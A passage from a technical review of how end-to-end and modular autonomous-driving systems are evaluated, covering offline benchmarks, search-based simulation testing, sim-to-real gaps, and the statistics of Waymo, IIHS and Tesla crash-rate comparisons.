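| NAVSIM v2, navtest (EPDMS) | 90.1 | SparseDriveV2 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
| NAVSIM v2, navhard (EPDMS) | 52.0 | EponaV2 | Yang and colleagues, July 2026 |
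| Bench2Drive driving score | 94.5 | TFv6 | Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, October 2026 |

TFv6 completed 86% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that uses exact information from the simulator instead of sensor data, scored 96.6. The LEAD network near the bottom of BridgeSim's results is a version of TFv6 trained on NAVSIM, so a very good result in one simulator doesn't guarantee that a related network will do well in another.

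Researchers also still report L2 errors on nuScenes. Yang and colleagues list twelve recent planners, many of which include language models with several billion parameters. Nine of the twelve have a larger L2 error than the one reported in 2023 for AD-MLP, which uses no camera images. The papers may use different scoring code, but a small L2 error on nuScenes is still poor evidence that a planner uses its cameras.

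There is a good case for using NAVSIM as a substitute for closed-loop testing, because it uses real sensor data, gives the same result every time and takes far less computing than CARLA. *BLUE* presents it as an approximation that comes closer to closed-loop quality than L2 error does, and says that it leaves out long interactions and compounding errors. The evidence supports that limited claim. A planner with a PDMS of 83 will probably drive worse than one with 92, at least if both are designs like those in Wang and colleagues' study.

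Developers increasingly need NAVSIM to separate planners with much closer scores, and the evidence that it can do so is weak. Of the 21 planners with a PDMS in the survey, 18 score between 89 and 92, a range in which planners with nearly equal scores have driven very differently. Many developers now use PDMS or EPDMS as the reward in further training, as Yang and colleagues describe. A network trained this way can raise its score by exploiting what the test leaves out, and DiffusionDriveV2's better NAVSIM score may be an example.

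Yang and colleagues recommend harder recordings such as navhard, where scores are still far from the maximum. Harder recordings should make it easier to tell planners apart, but they won't solve the problem of short plans. Zhao and colleagues took their 421 scenes from navhard, and the link between offline scores and driving still weakened once the drives lasted longer than four seconds.

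## From simulated failures to physical cars

Bench2Drive tests every planner on the same fixed routes, so a planner can fail there only in situations that somebody thought to include. In search-based testing, a program looks for other failures by generating roads or traffic situations, running the driving system through them in a simulator and using the results to make the next batch harder. These searches find hundreds of simulated failures, but a physical car may not fail in the same situations.

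### How a search finds failures

A tester first describes each scenario as a list of numbers, which for lane-keeping networks usually set the shape of a short road. Stocco names AsFault, which Gambi and colleagues built in 2019, as an early test generator.

The search also needs a measure, called fitness, of how close the car came to failing. Suppose a road has four bends, fitness is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, and a drive fails when that distance reaches one metre. The values in this example are made up, and negative angles are left turns.

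| Road | Bends (degrees) | Greatest distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, −20, 15, 5 | 0.3 m |
| B | 40, 10, −50, 20 | 0.8 m |
| C | 25, −45, 30, −10 | 0.7 m |
| D (first half of C, second half of B) | 25, −45, −50, 20 | 0.9 m |
| E (D with a sharper third bend) | 25, −45, −60, 20 | 1.1 m |

The search discards road A, joins parts of B and C (crossover), then changes one bend of the result at random (mutation). The resulting road, E, makes the car fail. Pass-or-fail results alone would not have shown that B and C were more promising than A.

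Without limits, such a search tends towards roads that nobody could drive. At 30 km/h, a bend with a radius of 7 metres requires a sideways acceleration of about 10 metres per second squared. That is around the limit of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt, so the network has not made a steering error if the car leaves the road there.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, describe a full search on Autoware Mini, a modular driving system. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. Three numbers define it: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. The search works as follows:

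1. Choose 20 scenarios spread evenly over the allowed values.
2. Run them and record how close the car came to the pedestrian. A distance below one metre while the car is moving counts as a failure.
3. Pick pairs of scenarios, favouring the more dangerous ones, then mix their numbers and shift some at random.
4. Run the new scenarios, keep the most dangerous and repeat for three hours.

By the end of such a search, most of the scenarios are dangerous, so a 60% failure rate does not measure how often the system would fail in ordinary driving.

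### Simulators that disagree

A search for failures favours any scenario that makes the car fail in the simulator, even if the simulator's own flaws cause the failure. Comparing two simulators gives some idea of how serious this problem is. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simulator that needs little computing power and a more accurate one. For Autoware Mini, the accurate simulator was CARLA, where the system had to detect obstacles with a simulated lidar. The other simulator gave it the obstacles' exact positions and used a simple formula for the car's motion. They also tested FrenetiX, a motion planner, with a different pair of simulators.

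The two simulators produced the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement came from scenarios without failures, and labelling every scenario safe would have matched the more accurate simulators more often than the less accurate simulators did. Fewer than one in ten of the failures in the less accurate simulators also occurred in the more accurate ones.

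The paper says that the cheap simulators mostly erred by missing failures, but its precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were two to three times as common as misses. It also seems to have swapped those figures between the two driving systems, since each system's figures give the agreement rate reported for the other.

A simulator can also produce different outcomes when the same scenario is repeated, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call flakiness in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. If a car fails in 30% of identical runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and three runs have a 34% chance. A search for failures keeps the runs that went badly, so it can also report a scenario as dangerous when the car failed only by chance. Rerunning the reported failures corrects for chance, but not for errors in the simulator, such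 as an inaccurate tyre model.

### Combining a cheap simulator with an accurate one

SimFusion tries to predict when the lightweight simulator can be trusted. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier on scenarios they had run in both simulators to predict whether the two would agree, using only the numbers that define each scenario. During the search, a new scenario goes to the lightweight simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and to the accurate one otherwise.

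They compared this with searches that used only one simulator and with searches that used a surrogate, a model that predicts a scenario's result so that the scenario doesn't have to be run in the accurate simulator. The table shows the average number of failures per search, counting only those that the accurate simulator confirmed. In the cut-in scenario, a slower car moves into the lane ahead.

| Scenario | Cheap only | Accurate only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
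|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, while running that simulator 31% fewer times. It also found more kinds of failure in all three scenarios, with similar failures counted as one kind.

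Sorokin and colleagues' own check suggests that the classifier contributes less to SimFusion's results than they claim. When they chose the simulator at random, SimFusion's advantage over random choice was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. Random choice would therefore still have found roughly twice as many failures as the accurate simulator alone. The classifier also did no better than always predicting agreement, which would give an F1 of about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX at the agreement rates above. The classifier's F1 was 0.87 and 0.86 in the two Autoware Mini scenarios and 0.75 for FrenetiX.

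Faster simulation doesn't fully explain the gain either. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than a search using only the accurate simulator, yet found more failures. It is unclear why mixing in less reliable results should steer a search towards real failures.

The method is much better for finding failures than for ruling them out. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less accurate simulator and reran them in the more accurate one. The car failed in 20% of those with a crossing pedestrian and 16% of those with FrenetiX. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, although both driving systems also run on full-size research vehicles.

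### A model car and its digital twin

*Mind the Gap!*, by the same group that later found offline and online tests in agreement, compared simulation with a physical car. The car was a one-sixteenth-scale Donkey Car, and its digital twin was a simulated copy of the car, camera and track. The track was 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. The car drove at up to 1.4 metres per second, with no other traffic.

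The researchers tested three network designs: NVIDIA's PilotNet, Chauffeur and Epoch. They drove 30 laps by hand in each world and trained each design twice, once on the real images and once on the simulated ones. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track, which makes the starting point fair. But the physical car and its simulated twin were always driven by separately trained networks, so a difference between the two worlds could come from the training as well as from the car.

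The Donkey Car could not measure its own position on the track, so the researchers trained a network to estimate it from camera images. They trained it on simulated images, for which they knew the exact position, after using CycleGAN to make the images look real. On real photographs taken at known positions, the network's average error was 2.3 centimetres.

In ordinary laps, the steering angles of the physical car and its twin did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but their positions on the track did, for all three designs. The physical car followed a more jagged path, with more frequent corrections. The paper suggests that this is because real images are noisier and a physical car takes time to respond to a command. At 1.4 metres per second, the car travels 14 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second, and the edge of the track is 26 centimetres from the centre. The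 driving also got worse when the battery ran low, so the researchers recharged it whenever the voltage fell below 11.8 volts.

Driving can therefore differ despite similar steering outputs, even when the network runs in a closed loop. Comparing steering distributions also ignores the order of the angles, much as an average prediction error does.

### Which failures transferred

To make the networks fail, the researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, for 95 one-lap tests per network and 285 in each world. A car could finish the lap, leave the track briefly and recover, or leave it for good. The table shows the combined results for the three designs.

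| Image change | Tests per world | Failed, twin | Failed, physical | Left for good, twin | Left for good, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 57 |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 285 | 197 | 206 | 152 | 191 |

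The paper reports that failures were more frequent and more severe on the physical car than in simulation. The difference in frequency is small, at 72% compared with 69%, and Epoch failed less often on the physical car. Severity differs much more, since the simulated car recovered after 45 of its 197 failures and the physical car after only 15 of 206.

Nearly all of the extra severe failures came from blur and changes to brightness, contrast or saturation. For noise, weather and resolution, the totals in simulation and on the physical track were close. A tester with only the simulator would therefore have judged the danger of artificial fog or snow on the physical track fairly well, but would have badly underestimated the effect of a change in lighting. Perhaps real images already vary in brightness and sharpness, so a further change pushes them past what the network can handle.

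The count of recoveries on the physical car may be too low. The network that estimated the car's position was trained only on images taken within about 23 centimetres of the centre, and the car counted as off the track at 26 centimetres, so the network may have missed brief excursions. That would hide some mild failures, but it cannot explain why more cars left the track for good.

Simulation and the car can have similar failure totals even if different tests failed in each, but a tester wants to know whether a particular simulated failure will recur on the car. The paper's table of matched tests implies that simulation and the car agreed on 58% of the corruption tests, but its counts do not fit the totals above if each test either passed or failed. Those totals alone show that at least 29 of the 285 tests passed in one setting and failed in the other, and the true number could be far higher.

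The researchers also tried an adversarial attack, adding to every image a fixed pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. Here the simulated car did worse, failing 32 of 36 tests compared with 22 for the physical car. The paper concludes that simulation overstates the danger of such attacks because its clean images are easier to manipulate. But eight of the ten extra failures came from Chauffeur, and PilotNet failed all of these tests on both cars. The study covered only three designs and used separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, so Chauffeur's physical version may simply have been harder to attack.

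The paper proposes using the network's uncertainty in simulation to reduce the number of physical tests. A test that passes in the simulator is repeated on the physical car only if the uncertainty was above the median. The paper reports that this halves the number of physical tests, but any cut-off at the median would skip about half. The method's usefulness depends on how many of the skipped tests would have failed on the physical car.

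The car and track also limit what the experiment can show. In a bend with a radius of one metre, a car at 1.4 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of about 2 metres per second squared, well within the grip of its tyres. The results are therefore better evidence about cameras and steering delays than about skidding or braking on a highway.

### From one simulator to another, with a twin as the reference

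Later research has used the Donkey Car's twin as a stand-in for the physical car. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) proposes "digital siblings", which means running the same tests in two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and the Udacity simulator, and combining the results. It then compares the combined results with the twin's. It justifies relying on the twin by reporting that the steering angles of three networks were statistically indistinguishable on the physical car and in the twin. *Mind the Gap!* found the same for steering but not for the car's position, which determines whether the car leaves the track.

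Stocco's lecture gives nine correlations between the siblings' results and the twin's, ranging from 0.39 to 0.94 across three networks. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that combining simulators can help testing, but warn that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with a physical car. Two simulators that both leave out the steering delay, for example, will share the resulting error.

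### Real computers on a simulated road

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with physical equipment. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving systems on small NVIDIA computers that a car might carry, while CARLA supplied the camera images from another machine. They deliberately dropped some of the images. The table shows the share of successful drives.

| System and task | 1% dropped | 2% dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
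|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet, following a lane | 100% | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| PilotNet, large curve | 98% | 98% | 93% | 85% |
| Modular system, overtaking | 97% | 88% | 74% | 55% |

An offline test could not detect this weakness in PilotNet. The network handles each image separately, so deleting a random tenth of the images in a recording would leave its average prediction error almost unchanged. On the road, the car continues with an old command when an image is missing.

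FaultGene is a language model that writes such tests automatically. Its tests showed the same trends, though they gave a success rate of 62% instead of 55% for overtaking with 10% of images dropped. The road, the tyres and the other traffic are still simulated, so these tests cover the computer and its timing but not most of the car.

### What the reality gap consists of

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. The difference has several sources, and fixing one leaves the others in place:

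- Sensors: a simulated camera may lack the noise, glare or wet lens of a real one.
- Vehicle dynamics: the simulated car may brake, steer or respond to commands differently.
- Traffic behaviour: simulated drivers may give way when real ones would not.
- Scenarios: the simulated road, weather or crash may be one that hardly ever occurs.

Research is uneven across these topics. Fifty-six of the studies deal with cameras, 50 with the realism of traffic, 37 with vehicle dynamics and 26 with whether test scenarios are valid. A study can count towards more than one topic.

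A difference between simulation and the road matters to a tester only if it changes the test result. A more realistic sky may have no effect on the steering, while a delay of a few hundredths of a second can decide whether the car stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to trace how each difference affects the car's behaviour and then whether it passes the test. Only 61 studies measured two or more of the four stages involved (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and three measured all four.

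They also want separate counts for failures that occur only in simulation, which waste engineers' time, and passes that occur only in simulation, which give false confidence and can leave a dangerous fault undiscovered. A single agreement rate combines the two, as SimFusion's figures show.

### How rarely anyone checks with a physical vehicle

In 55 of the 235 studies, the reference for comparison used real roads, traffic, sensors and vehicle controls. Fifty of those, or 21% of the total, included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware. The other five relied on existing recordings. Small model cars count as physical vehicles, so the share of studies that used a full-size car is probably lower.

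Even 21% is probably too high for driving research as a whole, because the review includes only studies that set out to address the gap and leaves out papers that test a system in CARLA without mentioning reality. Only eight of the 235 studies tested a complete end-to-end driving system. Yang and colleagues also list limited real-vehicle evaluation among the main difficulties in assessing current planners.

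A small number of physical tests can go further if simulation and reality are well correlated. One method that Lambertenghi and colleagues cite, Sim2Val, uses a statistical technique called control variates. Run a few tests both physically and in simulation, then run many more in simulation alone. With r̄ for the average physical result, s̄ for the simulator's average on the same tests and S̄ for its average on the large set, the estimate of physical performance is

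estimate = r̄ + c(S̄ − s̄)

where c is a weight chosen from the paired tests. If the paired tests happened to be unusually easy, the simulator's results reveal it and the formula corrects for it. With the best c and a very large simulated set, the variance of the estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and physical results.

Each physical test would be worth almost nine at a correlation of 0.94, the highest in Stocco's lecture, but only 1.2 at 0.39, the lowest. These correlations are with a digital twin, so they only illustrate the range. For the method to work, the paired tests must also be a fair sample of the larger set, so they can't be scenarios that a search picked because they went badly.

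### Simulators built from recordings

Newer simulators learn their images from real driving instead of drawing them with a game engine. Neural rendering reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions and produces views of it from new positions. A world model generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. Both should reduce the gap between simulated and real camera images. Of the 179 studies in the review that try to reduce this gap, six use neural rendering and 14 use diffusion models.

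Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that such images are still synthetic, even when they are made from real footage. Comparing them with the original recording is an easy test because the simulator was given that footage. A driving test also needs views from places the recording car never went, and the recording becomes less useful as the simulated car moves further from the original path. PilotNet's engineers ran into this problem when their networks learned to steer using the distortions in warped video. A world model must also generate other drivers' reactions, and there is no recording to check those against.

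Physical trials of these simulators have mostly tested their use for training. VISTA 2.0, an early example, synthesised sensor data from real drives, and the work included deploying a trained network on a full-size vehicle. comma.ai gave 500 users a network that had been trained in generated video. Both examples show that a network can learn something useful in such a simulator. Validating the simulator as a test would require showing that networks fail in it when, and only when, they fail on the road.

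### What carmakers and regulators need

*From Research to Practice*, a study with 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker, found doubts about simulation in industry too. Four of the practitioners proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions about end-to-end systems had the highest average rating, 4.40: how the switch from modular systems changes testing, and how to argue that testing is complete. The question of how to validate simulators, including game engines, neural rendering and diffusion models, and manage the gap between simulation and reality was next at 4.20. With five raters, one person changing one rating by a single point could account for the difference between 4.40 and 4.20, so the order means little.

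The researchers then searched for studies that could answer the top two questions. They found 16 on how to test end-to-end systems and only one on completeness. All 16 generate dangerous scenarios, and half of these studies use the kind of search described above. The practitioners thought a tool for comparing two versions of a system could help them check software updates. But a carmaker that has found 247 failures in a simulator still doesn't know how many remain, or whether the system is safe enough to sell.

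The same difficulty applies to approval rules. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's NATM guidelines cover how to evaluate the simulation tools behind a safety claim, and the standard ISO 21448 covers safety assessment more broadly. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that researchers still need to turn these aims into measurable criteria that specify which differences from reality are acceptable for a given claim and which experiments would establish the limit. They suggest starting with one defined class of scenarios and finding out how accurate a simulator must be to lead to the same decision as physical tests.

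## Crash rates from road miles

Counting crashes on public roads avoids the reality gap, because the car, the weather and the other drivers are all real. But serious crashes are rare. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven, so even a dangerous car can travel very far without a fatal crash.

### Driving without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, started with the easiest case, a fleet that has no deaths at all. If F is the chance of a death on any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

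(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%. It reaches 5% when Fn equals ln 20, which is about 3. After n miles without a death, the upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. Lowering that limit to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

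A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

### Showing an improvement

Measuring a death rate takes many more miles than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths to measure its rate to within 20%, because the relative random variation in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

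They also asked when a fleet could claim to be safer than human drivers. Write H for the human rate and suppose that the fleet's rate is lower by a fraction A. The claim succeeds if the upper end of the fleet's confidence interval falls below H. Solving for the distance gives

n = (1 − A)z² / (A²H)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 20% fewer deaths (A = 0.2), n is about 5 billion miles. Even then, chance would stop about half of such fleets from passing, and an 80% chance of passing takes about 11 billion miles. Because A is squared, small improvements are far harder to demonstrate than large ones.

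The table applies all three calculations to more common events, with the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a rate below the human one | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 5.0 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 70 million |
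| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 28 million |

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a comparison of injuries needs about a seventieth of the miles.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, concludes more optimistically that fleets in California, the United States and China need only millions of miles to validate a goal for fatal crashes. A fleet in Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles, because human drivers there already have so few fatal crashes. These results may differ less from the estimate of 275 million miles than they seem to, since that figure is also "in the millions" and the Swedish result follows the same logic as the 3/n rule.

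*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's miles, although nobody would build one without taking precautions first. Its author's group instead calculated how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have. Suppose the engineers think a car is equally likely to have one-tenth or twice the human death rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 89%. If that probability starts at 10%, it rises only to 47%. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the result depends heavily on the starting confidence.

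### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published far more driverless mileage than any other company. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Nearly 90% of those miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas.

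| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, and about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023. If the human rates are exact, the 95% confidence intervals for the reductions are about 85% to 99% for serious crashes and 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. The figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

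The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles corresponds to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 per 100 million miles is for crashes, so comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with it would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

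The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A second such study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found 79% fewer over 56.7 million miles. The fleet has since driven nearly five times as far, so the early miles can't account for the current result.

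### An outside check

Waymo chose the comparison, so an outside study is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers' main problem was deciding which incidents to count. Federal rules at the time required companies to report any physical contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents involving Waymo and other companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on the side. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each judgment, and they counted "maybe" cases as reportable.

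The result depends on which Waymo incidents are judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample, or about 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human rate. The researchers judged 64 to be reportable, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

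They acknowledge that the judgement is subjective, but Waymo's rate would rise to the human rate only if 139 of the 308 rejected incidents, or 45%, were actually reportable. Across all companies, the federal reports mention police involvement in only 16% of rejected incidents.

Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, with a confidence interval from 68% to 89%. That is very close to Waymo's own figure, although both studies rely on the company's count of its miles.

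Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo makes two large adjustments to the human injury rate. The first corrects for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which Waymo assumes are 32% of the total. Without this correction, the human rate would be 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would still be large, at 74% instead of 82%.

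The second adjustment gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Its effect seems small in some places and very large in San Francisco. The next table compares Waymo's human rates, without the correction for unreported crashes, with the IIHS rates, which have neither adjustment. All rates are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Human rate, Waymo's method | Human rate, IIHS |
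|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.3 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.7 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 4.6 | 1.27 |

The two methods agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo's driving was concentrated in the dense centre. If so, Waymo's rate is the fairer comparison, but its reported 90% reduction in San Francisco also depends heavily on how the company models the risk of different streets. The reduction there is 76% using the IIHS figures.

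Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. It ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the adjusted human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. A larger percentage reduction in one city therefore doesn't mean that Waymo's cars drive better there.

Some critics object to using average human drivers as the baseline. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that the average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. A study of 25 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, partly addresses this objection by including a comparison with drivers of recent cars. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for all drivers and 86% lower than for drivers of recent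 cars. Injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively.

Emergency braking can't explain the size of the reduction either. Waymo estimates that it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. The objection about distracted and drunk drivers is harder to answer, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider average drivers a legitimate baseline but add that outperforming them does not make a system "safe".

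### Which crashes remain

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. The table shows injury crashes over the 271 million miles.

| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
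| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the human total. In most of them, the Waymo was probably the car in front. Among two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, other drivers ran into a Waymo 13 times and a Waymo ran into another car twice. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40% below the human rate, but with so few crashes, the true rate could be slightly above the human one. The totals don't show whether a Waymo was hit while stopped at a light, when it could do little about the driver behind, or after braking for no reason, which makes such a crash more likely.

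The rear-end figures also show why a crash type's share of the total can mislead. The rear-end share of Waymo's injury crashes roughly tripled while the rate of rear-end injury crashes fell by half. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, published in October 2026, compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA. This method needs no mileage, a great advantage because most companies don't publish any, but the mix alone can't show whether a company had more or fewer crashes of a given type.

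### Deaths and freeways

Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. The IIHS study found none in its 50 million miles, but even at the study's rate for human drivers, a fleet would be involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none about a third of the time.

At the same human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles. A fleet would need to have had at most one to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. This is a rough guide, since the mix of cities has changed, but it suggests that a useful comparison of fatal crashes is no longer decades away.

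Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the study. Waymo has since driven a limited distance on freeways and plans to report a separate rate when it has enough miles. Its published rates therefore provide no direct evidence about high-speed driving.

### Tesla and supervised driving

Waymo's system also differs from the networks tested offline in earlier sections. Its cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, other software checks the planned path, and remote staff can advise the car in unusual situations. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore not evidence that a single network steering from camera images would do as well.

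Tesla comes closer to that design. Since 2024, it has described its supervised driving software as an end-to-end network that works from cameras, and it publishes the distance its customers drive per crash with the software on. But the customer must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) distinguishes such Level 2 systems from Level 4 systems like Waymo's, which need no supervision under the conditions they are designed for.

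A supervised crash rate measures the driver and the software together. If the software alone would crash once every 10,000 miles and the driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes, the supervised car would crash once every million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had a police-reported crash about every 246,000 miles, so the supervised car would look about four times as safe as a human driver, even though the software alone would crash about 25 times as often as a human driver.

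Crash rates also depend on where people use the software. Suppose that, with or without the software, cars crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million on other roads. If people do 80% of their supervised driving on freeways but only 40% of their driving overall, the supervised rate is 1.6 and the overall rate is 2.8. The software appears to prevent 43% of crashes even though it has no effect. Comparing the two kinds of road separately removes this problem, but drivers may still switch the software off when the road or weather looks difficult.

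A driverless service avoids the first problem, because no one behind the wheel can prevent a crash. But US companies have to report their crashes and not their miles. Teoh and colleagues note that operators of Level 4 vehicles other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, so Tesla's driverless service can't be compared with Waymo's on equal terms. Cruise, another robotaxi company, had 41 incidents with its driverless cars that the IIHS researchers judged reportable. Without Cruise's mileage, that number could reflect a poor crash rate or simply a lot of driving.

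### Why disengagements are a poor measure

When test cars have a safety driver, researchers can count disengagements, the times when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. Disengagements happen far more often than crashes, so researchers can estimate their rate quickly from a small fleet. California has collected disengagement reports from companies testing there, and researchers were analysing them by 2017, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

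A disengagement records a decision by the safety driver or the system, and only some disengagements prevent a crash. Suppose that company A tests on quiet roads and tells its drivers to wait as long as they safely can. They take over every 20,000 miles, and one takeover in five prevents a crash. Company B tests downtown and tells its drivers to intervene at the first doubt. They take over every 5,000 miles, but only one takeover in 50 prevents a crash. Company A looks four times better by miles per disengagement, but without the takeovers its cars would have crashed every 100,000 miles, while company B's would have crashed every 250,000 miles on harder roads.

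The count also gives companies a bad incentive, because a driver who hesitates before taking over improves the score. PilotNet's autonomy percentage has the same weakness.

Kalra and Paddock describe a better use of these events, in which developers work out afterwards what the car would have done if nobody had intervened. This separates takeovers that prevented a crash from those that did not. But the answer depends on a model of how the car and the other drivers would have behaved, so the reality gap applies here too. And once a company removes the safety driver, nobody is left in the car to disengage the system.

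### New cities, snow and retrained networks

A fleet's crash rate reflects the whole service, so it doesn't show which factors prevented crashes. If a Waymo car avoids a pedestrian, the reason may be the lidar, the planner, a lower speed or the choice of route. Carmakers can't assume that copying one of these factors will reduce crashes by the same amount.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Waymo's results in Atlanta are somewhat encouraging, since its injury-crash rate there was 87% below the human rate over 8.6 million miles. The reported 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. Early results from a new city can also look too unfavorable. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that was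 based on two crashes. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

None of the five areas gets much snow, so no amount of driving in Phoenix will show how the cars handle it.

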